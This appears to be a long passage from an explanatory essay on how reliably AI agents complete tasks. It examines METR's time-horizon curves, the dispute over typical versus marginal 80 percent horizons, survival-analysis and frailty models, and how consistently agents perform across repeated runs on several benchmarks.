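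Only one of the alternatives treats repeated runs of a task as related. It assumes that each task has its own success probability, scattered around the curve, and that the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.1. Barry chose that value rather than estimating it from the runs. A correlation this low describes an agent whose failures are mostly random from run to run, so even this fit assumes how the failures divide between task differences and randomness.

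None of the refits can distinguish an agent that fails each trivial task once in 200 runs from one that always fails one trivial task in 200, because the cap would fit both equally well.

### The dispute over the 80 percent horizon

In the worked example with five-times-harder tasks, the agent's 80 percent horizon is one hour on tasks of average difficulty for their length and 27 minutes on tasks drawn at random. Jonas Moss named these the typical and the marginal horizon in a 2026 LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The two horizons are equal at 50 percent, including in this example.

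Moss used an item-response model, a method developed for exams. It estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, so a student isn't penalized for getting hard questions. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Each task has a difficulty, which depends on how long it takes humans plus a random deviation, and a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer.

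For a leading model of late 2025, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Moss got a typical 80 percent horizon of around 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss argued that because METR ignores the variation in difficulty, its 80 percent horizon is roughly a typical one and overstates what the model can do on a random task by about a factor of ten.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, replied in the comments on Moss's post that METR's figure is closer to marginal. The points near one hour in METR's fit include every run on every task of about that length, whether hard or easy. METR never calculates an average difficulty for a given length, so it can't identify the typical task. Barry agreed. A model with an explicit term for the scatter in difficulty has to average over it afterwards to get a marginal horizon, but without that term, the fitted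 slope already reflects the scatter.

Moss agreed that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but still doubted that it was marginal, because a marginal horizon requires averaging over the random deviations and METR's method doesn't do that.

On this point Kwa and Barry have the better argument. The company could find its agent's marginal success rate on two-hour tasks by running all 90 and counting the successes. It wouldn't need to know how difficult each task was, because the count already averages over difficulty. METR's curve does the same by fitting the counts at different task lengths. The curve can have the wrong shape, as the refits show, but that is a different problem. Fithian also provides some direct evidence by fitting a model that explicitly averages over difficulty. For the strongest AI systems, its curves nearly coincided with those of a plain logistic fit.

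Kwa expected that correcting METR's 42 minutes for errors in the human times would give a somewhat longer marginal horizon, and that removing the scatter in difficulty would give an even longer typical horizon. But Moss's marginal horizon is 5 minutes, which is shorter than METR's figure.

| Estimate of the 80 percent horizon | Leading model of late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Moss, typical | about 110 minutes |
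| Barry, marginal | about twice METR's figure |
| METR, fitted curve | 42 minutes |
| Moss, marginal | about 5 minutes |

Barry's own Bayesian model also estimates marginal horizons. For recent leading models, its 80 percent horizons were about twice as long as METR's, which would mean nearly an hour and a half here. Its 50 percent horizons were often somewhat longer too, and most of the differences were within the margins of error. Barry suspected that the two Bayesian models disagree because experts guessed the lengths of some tasks. Moss estimated a single amount of scatter in difficulty for all tasks. If an expert guessed 30 minutes for a task that really takes two hours, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard 30-minute task, and the expert's error adds to the scatter. Barry handled timed and guessed tasks separately and calculated his horizons for timed tasks only. Moss found this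 explanation plausible.

The scatter in task difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Moss's drop, because a marginal horizon of 5 minutes is too short even for the scatter that Moss reported. If difficulties follow a normal distribution and one standard deviation is a factor of 4.7, averaging over them shortens the 80 percent horizon by less than a factor of four, however steep the curve is. The marginal horizon would then be at least about 27 minutes. With METR's 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 (4 hours 49 minutes), it would be about 55 minutes, which is fairly close to METR's figure. The rest of Moss's drop must come from another part of the model, likely discrimination, which Moss lets vary from task to task. Barry noted that this variation also has to be included when calculating a horizon. If some tasks barely separate strong models from weak ones, an agent's success rate on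 them stays well below 80 percent even when they are very short.

All three now agree that a user facing a random task needs the marginal horizon, and that METR's fit does not estimate the typical one. They have not settled how long the marginal horizon is. Estimates for this one model run from 5 minutes to nearly an hour and a half, although the low end looks like an outlier. Narrowing the range would require the individual human times, which would let a statistical model separate errors in task length from real differences in difficulty. Moss had only one average per task, and thought any estimate from such data would depend heavily on its assumptions.

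Even perfect measurements of the typical and marginal horizons would not show whether an agent's failures come from differences between tasks or from randomness between runs. The ratio of the two horizons depends on how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, but a task that is hard for its length may have a success probability of 0 or of 0.4. The typical curve is also ambiguous, since it can be steep either because the agent's results rarely vary between runs of the same task or because the statistical model has counted some of that variation as differences in difficulty.

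### Which horizon answers which question

A company that gives an agent whatever two-hour tasks come in, and wants to know what share it will complete correctly, needs the marginal success rate for two-hour tasks. The marginal 80 percent horizon is the task length below which four in five tasks will succeed. METR's published figure is the closest available estimate of that horizon, and Barry's refits suggest it is more likely too short than too long, at least for work that resembles METR's tasks.

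The typical horizon suits someone who already knows that a task is of ordinary difficulty for its length. A team that has given the agent many similar jobs may know this. A person who has only read the task description usually doesn't, because what makes a task hard for an agent may not make it hard for a person. Using a typical horizon for an unsorted queue of work would overestimate the agent.

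The choice between the typical and marginal horizons affects forecasts less than the size of the disagreement suggests. Moss found that switching between them moved the projected dates by about a year, because it shifts the whole trend without changing its growth much.

Correcting a fitted curve for errors in task length can make forecasts worse. A manager deciding whether to use an agent normally has only a guess at how long the task would take a person. If that guess is about as accurate as those of METR's experts, a curve fitted to guessed lengths, with its flat slope, is the right one for the forecast. A corrected curve would overstate how well the manager can predict the agent's success, because it assumes that the true length is known.

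Neither horizon is useful to someone who runs one task every night, because both are averages over many tasks and this user needs the success probability of that task.

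## Hazard-rate models and hidden differences between tasks

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. Several researchers have tried to explain the decline with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death or machine failure. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which for AI agents is measured per minute of human work rather than per minute of the agent's running time.

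### A constant chance of failure

The simplest hazard-rate model is also the clearest statement of the view that failures are random. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of human work, whatever the task. If it has an even chance of getting through h hours of work, it has one chance in four of getting through 2h and one in eight of getting through 3h. In general,

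success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The 50 percent horizon h is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of getting each day's work right has a 25 percent chance of getting two days' work right, so it can't reliably do a two-day task by doing a one-day task twice. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the run, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

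Setting 2^(−t/h) to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h, so the reliability gap, h/t, is 1/0.32, or about 3.1. As a check, three stretches of work at 80 percent each give 0.8³ = 0.51, close to the 50 percent expected at h. The gap doesn't depend on h, so it should be the same for every agent.

That was a reasonable fit when Ord wrote. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 and 15 minutes, a fourfold gap, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall as the logistic curves, with one free parameter instead of two. He made no formal comparison and described the constant rate as only roughly true.

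The gaps of later agents are harder to reconcile with it. On METR's newer suite, Zhao's fitted slopes for ten leading models give gaps from 4.0 for Gemini 3 Pro to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The adjustments that METR's statistician tried for Opus 4.6 reduce its gap to between four and six, still well above 3.1.

### A rate that falls with length

Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, argued that hazards are rarely constant. People, for instance, are much likelier to die in infancy than in the decades that follow. In January 2026 he refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up from a constant rate. Written in terms of the 50 percent horizon, it is

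success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When the shape parameter κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rate rises with task length when κ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when κ is below 1. The reliability gap becomes 3.1^(1/κ), so a tenfold gap requires κ = log 3.1 / log 10, or about 0.5. At that value the hazard rate halves every time the task length quadruples.

The company's agent from the earlier sections has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a tenfold gap. A Weibull curve can match both figures, but a half-life curve can match only the first.

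| Task length | Half-life | Weibull, κ = 0.5 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 93% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 0.1% | 12% | 20% |

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. He concluded that agents get better as a task goes on rather than accumulating errors, and that people improve more, because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

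The Weibull curve fit no better overall than METR's. Each curve had the better score for seven models on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. The curves differ mostly for very short and very long tasks, where there is little data.

Even so, Hamilton's result changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on February 4, 2026, Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a half-life. What persuaded him was κ being significantly below 1 for every model. A closer fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one it contains. He also pointed out how little anyone knows about high reliability, since the Weibull fit's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the logistic fit's.

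### Frailty

Ord and Hamilton both interpret a falling rate as something that happens during a task, but demographers have known for decades that a group's rate can fall even when no individual's rate does. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, showed that ordinary life tables underestimate how fast individuals age because they ignore differences between people. Demographers call these differences frailty, which Manton, Stallard and Vaupel (1986) define as an unobserved variable that represents everything about a person's endowment for longevity. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are more robust on average, and their death rate is lower than it would have been if everyone were alike.

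*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. Each person may become less likely to reoffend, or there may be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant rate. In the paper's calculation, 80 percent of the population has a rate of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest have a rate of 0.01. The combined rate starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units, when nine in ten of those who have not reoffended belong to the low-rate group.

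The same can happen with tasks. Suppose half of the company's tasks at every length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The task descriptions don't show which is which. Ord's model is exactly right for each task.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Successes lost if tasks were 30 minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
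| 30 minutes | 98% | 50% | 74% | 18% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 25% | 61% | 12% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| 4 hours | 87% | 0.4% | 44% | 2% |

The right-hand column shows the hazard rate inferred from the pooled results. It falls by a factor of nine, even though an extra half hour always reduces the agent's successes by 50 percent on hard tasks and 1.7 percent on easy ones. The pooled rate falls because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes. At two hours, about 94 percent of the successes are on easy tasks.

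The 80 percent horizon in this example is 21 minutes, so the gap is 5.6, compared with 3.1 for each kind of task alone. Mixing tasks with different constant rates always widens the gap.

In principle, hidden differences between tasks could explain all of the observed gap. Zhao shows that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, which means a gap of four or more, exactly matches some mixture of constant-rate tasks, as does any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant rate, varied the rates between tasks, and fitted a Weibull curve to single runs. The fit returned κ = 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard rate.

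Frailty also weakens the argument that persuaded Ord. METR tests all its models on largely the same tasks. If those tasks differ in ways that human time doesn't capture, every model's κ will come out below 1, so finding this in fourteen models is not much stronger evidence of improvement during a run than finding it in one.

In a footnote to his 2025 half-life paper, Ord wrote that some tasks are probably easier than others per unit of time, that averaging them would make the hazard rate appear to decline, and that a constant rate could still hold for each task. His 2026 post doesn't return to the point. Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data, and that a long task can be easy, but he doesn't consider hidden differences between tasks as a reason for the falling rate.

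Comparing agents with people is harder because METR's human curve pools different people as well as different tasks, while each agent's curve comes from a single agent. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing people of different ability would flatten the human curve. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4 percent. (Ord gives about 6 percent, which looks like a slip, since 12 hours is eight half-lives.) Better error correction could explain the difference, but so could a mix of strong and weak contractors.

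Hamilton could still be right. An agent might well make most of its fatal mistakes early, when it interprets the instructions and chooses an approach, and then do routine work for the rest of the run. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same fitted curve.

### Following one run over time

Survival analysis normally follows the same individuals until they die or the study ends, but METR's data contain only a length for each task and a success or failure for each run. A failed run of a two-hour task doesn't show whether the agent went wrong in the first ten minutes or the last. The left and right ends of the curve also describe different tasks, which in METR's original suite mostly came from different benchmarks.

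Treating the curve as the history of a run therefore requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a 20-hour one. No task in METR's suite appears at two lengths, so the assumption can't be tested with these data.

Repeated runs can partly resolve this. If every task has a constant hazard rate, succeeding in both of two runs of a two-hour task is as likely as succeeding in one run of a four-hour task. In the example above, both probabilities are 44 percent. If the hazard rate falls during a task, two short runs are riskier than one run of twice the length, because each short run includes the riskier early period. Zhao used this to test the direction of the hazard. Across METR's two data releases, none of the main analyses showed a falling rate for any model. A falling rate would make succeeding twice at a task as likely as succeeding once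 at a task more than 2 times as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, the factor was about 1.45, with an interval of 1.2 to 1.9.

This is evidence against Hamilton's reading, but it depends on the assumptions. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 rose just past 2. On the newer suite, no leading model's interval excluded a constant rate once Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A factor below 2 could mean that errors compound as a run goes on, or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

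Settling this requires data on when in a run failures occur. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, follows each agent for up to 20 steps and records the first step at which it makes a claim that ends the episode. It treats runs with no such claim as unfinished, as a medical trial treats patients who are still alive at the end. The hazard rate at step 10 then comes from the runs that reached step 10.

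Even this isn't enough if the runs come from different tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the rate at any step is an average over the runs that have survived to it, so frailty, here the hidden differences between tasks, can still distort it. The remedy is to run the same task many times and analyze each task separately. If the hazard were constant, half of the surviving runs on each of the company's hard tasks would fail in each half hour of work. If Hamilton is right, failures on a single task would instead cluster near its start.

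A falling failure rate within one task could still have two explanations. Each run might become safer as it goes on, or the rate might fall without any run becoming safer, because runs that by chance began with a bad plan fail early and leave the runs with good plans. An experimenter could separate these explanations by starting several runs from the same halfway point.

The step-level studies so far mostly suggest instead that errors build up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in repeated runs on one benchmark, with the model and task held fixed, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave the standard path if the previous call had left it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured reliability per step and concluded that the hazard accelerates. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long,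 a constant hazard rate would give a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, but the model succeeded on 22 percent.

That study's average over all ten models fell much less, from 76 to 51 percent, so the pattern isn't uniform. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1 percent of short tasks and 25 percent of very long ones. For DeepSeek V3 the figures were 2 and 11 percent. If a long task were a short one continued, as the prefix assumption holds, each model would fail this early equally often at both lengths. The long tasks were harder from the beginning, at least for these models, so a curve across task lengths mixes that difference with whatever happens later in the run.

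### Task length as a rating

Jacob Hilton proposed a different mechanism in a forum post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. In Ord's model, a long task is harder because it has more steps. Hilton suggests that a long task is also more likely to contain one very hard step, and that the hardest step determines the outcome.

He turned this into a contest. The task draws N random numbers, which stand for the difficulty of its steps, and the agent draws A numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. All A + N numbers are equally likely to be the largest, so

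success rate = A / (A + N) = 1 / (1 + N/A)

If N is proportional to task length, this becomes 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1 and a fourfold gap. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, in which each side has a score and the odds of winning are the ratio of the scores. Chess ratings are logarithms of such scores. Here the scores are the task's length and the agent's horizon, so an agent fails two times out of three on a task twice as long as its horizon.

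Hilton compared the prediction with METR's original data and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 models. He expected slopes slightly below 1 because errors in the human times flatten the curve. The slope of 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 is further off. But his model also predicts about the same slope for all agents tested on the same tasks, and METR's later comparison supports that, since the fit with one shared slope predicted new results best. That fit gives a fivefold gap for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86.

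Hilton acknowledged that both models are incomplete, since Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors and his own leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would be a gauntlet, in which the agent must pass a series of steps of varying difficulty. If the steps were all equally hard, this would give Ord's model, and if one were much harder than the rest, it would give something close to Hilton's. He didn't know what the curve would look like between those two cases.

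Hilton's post doesn't specify which random numbers stay the same when the agent retries a task, though that determines what repeated runs would show. The following figures are for a task as long as the agent's 50 percent horizon, so A = N.

| What changes between runs | Per-task success probability | Intraclass correlation | Both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's numbers and the agent's | 0.5 on every task | 0 | 25% |
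| Only the agent's numbers | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 33% |
| Neither | 0 or 1 | 1 | 50% |

The middle case seems the most natural, since a task's hardest step stays the same between runs, but the agent may or may not think of the right idea. If the hardest step has difficulty x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent fails when all N of its numbers fall below x, which has probability x^N. Across tasks, x^N is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and so is the success probability, 1 − x^N. The top row shows the random agent and the bottom row shows the split agent.

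The half-life model has the same ambiguity. Ord's description suggests that each step carries a new chance of failure on every run, but the same curve could come from an agent with a fixed skill level that always completes steps below that level and always fails steps above it. If each step has the same chance of being too hard, the share of tasks with no such step halves with every h hours of task length. With a horizon of two hours, this agent would complete 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 25 percent of four-hour tasks, as Ord's curve predicts, but it would fail the same tasks every time.

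## What repeated runs of the same task show

In an FAQ on its results page, METR reports how GPT-5's results varied across repeated runs of the same task. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result on 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3 percent, of tasks. The actual share was about 67 percent.

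That rules out the random agent and the split agent. The mixed agent, with its three equal groups of tasks, fits well, but so do other agents. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 always completed may have had p = 0.9 and shown no failures by luck, and its middle third may contain few tasks with p = 0.5.

If an agent succeeds half the time overall and gets the same result in all six runs on two thirds of its tasks, its intraclass correlation must lie in the narrow range between 0.66 and 0.76. At the lower end, its success probability on each task is 0, 0.5 or 1. At the upper end, it is 0.93 on half the tasks and 0.07 on the other half. METR's thirds are rounded, so the true range is somewhat wider. These tasks all take people roughly the same time, so differences in length explain little of the correlation.

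### All 228 tasks and 26 AI systems

Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen examined the repeated runs in all of METR's public data. They started from the version of METR's curve that has the same slope for all AI systems. In that model, p depends only on the system and the task's length, and runs are independent. If the fitted probabilities were right, about 60 percent of run sets (all the runs of one system on one task) would either all succeed or all fail, but 83 percent did.

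The 60 percent figure is far higher than the 3 percent for a coin-flipping agent because in most pairings of a system and a task, the system nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. GPT-4 had a 50 percent horizon of about four minutes, so it fails nearly every run of a ten-hour task under any theory of failure. For the same reason, the 83 percent is not comparable with GPT-5's 67 percent, which covers only tasks near GPT-5's limit. If the company also gave the mixed agent 90 routine tasks that it always completes, its share of unanimous tasks over six runs would rise from 68 to 84 percent, even though the agent had not changed.

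The share of sets with mixed results is more informative, at 17 percent observed against 40 percent predicted. How much of the variation lies between tasks depends on what produced those mixed sets. They could all come from tasks with a 50 percent chance of success, while every other task always succeeds or always fails. Or every pairing of agent and task could have a success probability of about 0.97 or 0.03, so that a run occasionally goes against the usual result. Assuming six runs in every set, these two extremes put the share of variation that lies between tasks of a given length at 0.4 to 0.7.

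Nguyen and Fithian then built a model that allows for this. Each task has a hidden difficulty θ and each system an ability α, and

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

where β is the same for all systems. The difficulty θ is made up of a part that depends on the task's length, a part shared by its family of similar tasks (there are 79 families) and a part of its own. Because all the systems attempt largely the same tasks, a task that is unusually hard for its length shows up as a run of poor results from many of them, and the model can estimate its difficulty.

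Difficulty alone does not account for the agreement between runs, because two systems of equal overall ability may perform very differently on the same task. The model therefore uses the equation to set a central value, then draws the actual p for each system on each task from a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) around it. A correlation ρ, shared by all systems, sets how widely p varies. At ρ = 0, p always equals the central value and the runs are independent. As ρ approaches 1, p is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

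For a task with a central value of one half, all six runs agree 3 percent of the time if ρ = 0, 9 percent if ρ = 0.1, and 45 percent if ρ = 0.5. Barry assumed ρ = 0.1 in one of his refits of METR's data. The resulting 9 percent is far below GPT-5's agreement rate of two thirds, so the refit probably treated failures as much more random than they are.

The correlation also affects how much repeated runs add to the fit. When runs of the same task mostly agree, a sixth run adds little to the first five, so the model gives less weight to pairings with many runs.

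### Professional and coding benchmarks

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) separates the variance between tasks from the variance between runs of the same task. It uses Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that programs grade against experts' answers, with partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on each of 87 tasks. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so the intraclass correlation, the between-task share of the total, was 0.78. Correcting for the small number of runs would lower this to between 0.73 and 0.77.

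Counting only full passes gives a similar result. Sonnet passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once and 12 of them every time. It passed 19.3 percent of all runs, so it must have passed about 40 percent of its runs on the 12 it passed only sometimes. That puts the intraclass correlation for passing or failing between 0.73 and 0.82. The noise was also concentrated in the tasks that moved between fail, partial and pass, where the standard deviation of the score averaged 0.350 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.007 on the median task. None of this came from the grading programs, which returned the same verdict on all 108 tasks in the benchmark when Sediqin and colleagues ran them five times on the same output.

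The same team found less consistency on Terminal-Bench, which has 66 tasks that agents carry out at a command line and either pass or fail. Over five runs, the result changed on 27 percent of tasks for Claude Opus 5.5, 30 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 36 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 42 percent for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those at least once in the other four. Its results were still far from purely random, since an agent whose chance of passing each task equaled Fable 5.1's overall success rate would have changed its result on 88 percent of them.

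Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 500 software repair tasks ten times, more runs per task than any other study here. Their pass@5 and pass^5 figures can be compared with what a random agent with the same single-run success rate would get.

| Agent | One run | At least one of five | Same, random agent | All five | Same, random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
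| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

If the agents were split agents, the three observed figures in each row would be the same. Devstral-2, the stronger of the two, is closer to that. In five attempts per task, it failed to solve almost a quarter of the tasks even once, whereas a random agent would have missed fewer than one in a hundred.

The benchmark scores offer a check, because an agent's total over 500 tasks changes from one complete pass to the next only through run-to-run randomness. If Devstral-2 had the same chance of success on every task, the standard deviation of its total would be about 2.15 percentage points. The observed figure was 1.1 points, so the variance was about a quarter of what it would be in that case. That leaves roughly three quarters of the variance in outcomes to differences between tasks. The check is rough because a standard deviation estimated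 from ten passes is imprecise.

### Where randomness is large

In another scaffold, R2E-Gym, the same Devstral-2 model solved about 35 percent of the tasks in a single run at a temperature of zero, and its pass@5 was 24.9 percentage points higher. That is the largest gain from repetition among the twelve configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, and nearly twice the model's gain in the smaller scaffold. The model could solve many more of the tasks than a single run in R2E-Gym suggested, but it did not solve them consistently.

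Difficult tasks can also produce mostly random results. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 107 operations research tasks, such as planning routes or staff schedules. The agent has to write a program that finds a valid plan, and a hidden checker tests whether the plan is good enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted every task three times.

Three runs per task make it easy to measure randomness. For a task with success probability p, pass@3 minus pass^3 is 1 − (1 − p)^3 − p^3 = 3p(1 − p), which is three times the variance within the task. The three success rates that Li and colleagues report are therefore enough to calculate the intraclass correlation.

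| Tasks | Success per run | Passed at least once | Passed all three times | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32) | 39.6% | 18 | 7 | 0.52 |
| Medium (41) | 28.5% | 18 | 6 | 0.52 |
| Hard (34) | 13.7% | 11 | 1 | 0.17 |

On the hard tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's results look much like those of an agent that passes at random with a low success rate. An agent with a 0.137 chance of passing each of the 34 tasks on each run would be expected to pass about 12 at least once and none all three times. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 11 at least once and 1 all three times. The 0.17 is a loose estimate because there are so few tasks, but it suggests that the hardest tasks aren't necessarily the ones an agent fails every time.

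*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of industrial quality analysis, shows the opposite. Its tests ran 13 recent agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, three times on each of 97 tasks. The agent analyses data from a production process in stages, and sometimes an early check shows that the planned analysis would be invalid. Across the agents, pass@3 ranged from 23 to 37 percent and pass^3 from 10 to 29 percent. Even the highest pass@3 combined with the lowest pass^3 would give an intraclass correlation of about 0.4, so none of the 13 agents can be much below that.

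Eighteen of these tasks required the agent to switch to a different analysis partway through. Only two of the 13 agents completed any of the 18 in all three runs, and the most any agent completed was two. Most of these failures came from a repeated mistake rather than bad luck. In 216 of the 234 first attempts (13 agents on 18 tasks each), the agent went on to calculate figures that the failed check had made meaningless. In 6, it followed the correct route.

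Model quality is a weak predictor of consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but less consistent on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, where its results changed between runs on 38 percent of tasks, compared with 22 percent for Opus 5.

### Assistants and customer service

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. They also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so for those models the variation comes from sources such as rounding and server load.

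Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. A harsh measure doesn't explain this, since with five runs an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much better at completing tasks, but the overall reliability score (which also covers robustness to changes in the task and the accuracy of the agent's confidence) rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

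Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a problem. A simpler possible explanation is that a weak model fails the same tasks every time, which gives it a perfect score for outcome consistency.

They also found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, although one might expect medium tasks to vary most, because p should be closest to one half there. The steady trend would occur if the difficulty at which a given model has an even chance of success is near one end of GAIA's range or outside it.

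The customer service result rests on only 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues dropped the other 24 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was uniformly higher on the cleaned set, but consistency did not reliably improve. That makes sense if agents had failed some of the discarded tasks in every run, because a task failed every time gets full marks for consistency.

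These scores suggest that a business whose agent handles each request once will serve some customers well and others, with identical requests, badly. They don't measure how often a working customer service system fails.

### Training that made an agent steadier

All of these studies observe agents as they are, but Milletarì and Kundu also compared an open model before and after further training, using the same business tasks from the Thinkingbox benchmark. The further training improved single-run results, but the gain had almost disappeared by pass@20.

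Pass@20 is close to a count of the tasks that an agent can do at all. A task with p = 0.2 has a 99 percent chance of at least one success in 20 runs, and one with p = 0.05 still has a 64 percent chance. Training that moves a task from p = 0.4 to p = 0.6 adds 20 points to its single-run success rate and almost nothing to its pass@20, while training that moves a task from p = 0 to p = 0.3 raises its pass@20 from 0 to almost 1.

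Training therefore seems to have reduced one kind of failure but barely changed the other, which is evidence that the two are different.

Training may still have made some new tasks solvable. With about 500 tasks in all, ten newly solvable ones would have raised pass@20 by only about two percentage points, a difference that could easily go unnoticed. The result is also limited to one model of moderate size and one kind of training.

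### What a few runs cannot show

Most of these studies run each task three to six times. That is enough to show that results vary, but when every run of a task has the same outcome, so few runs provide little information about that task. If an agent succeeds in all n runs, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at the 95 percent confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
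|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent that succeeds in all eight of its runs could still fail almost one time in three. Showing that a nightly job fails at most one time in a hundred takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Repeated runs support firmer conclusions about a group of tasks than about a single task. If p varies smoothly between two-hour tasks, following a beta distribution that reproduces METR's thirds for GPT-5, the intraclass correlation is 0.70. GPT-5 would then complete about 97 percent of the tasks it had completed six times out of six on a seventh run, because few tasks in the group have an intermediate p. Among the tasks it had failed six times, about 3 percent would succeed on the seventh run. Twenty more runs would solve about a quarter of those failed tasks, whereas the mixed agent would never solve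 any. Six runs cannot distinguish these two agents, even though retrying failed tasks would help only the first.

Five repeats of a task can all give the same result and still be misleading. Sediqin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash got full marks on a task from Agents' Last Exam, then scored zero on all five repeats. Across the five agents they tested, all five repeats fell in the same band (pass, partial or fail) in 181 sets, and in 16 of these the original run had landed in a different band.

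Whole batches of runs can differ too. The intraclass correlation of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from a campaign in which 25 percent of the 87 tasks changed band. The team then ran 50 of those tasks five more times under the same settings, and 23 changed band, when about 13 were expected. They could not say which campaign was more typical and reported both. If the second was more typical, the true correlation is lower than 0.78.

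Defective tasks bias the estimate in the other direction. A task with a wrong answer key fails a correct agent every time, and the failure looks like a gap in the agent's ability. If an agent has p = 0.8 on every sound task, its failures are entirely random, and one task in ten is broken, its intraclass correlation is 0.29 instead of 0. If almost half the tasks are faulty, as in the original airline set, the measure reflects the benchmark more than the agent. METR checks its tasks more carefully than most, but a few broken ones among those GPT-5 always failed would still make its failures look more consistent than they are.

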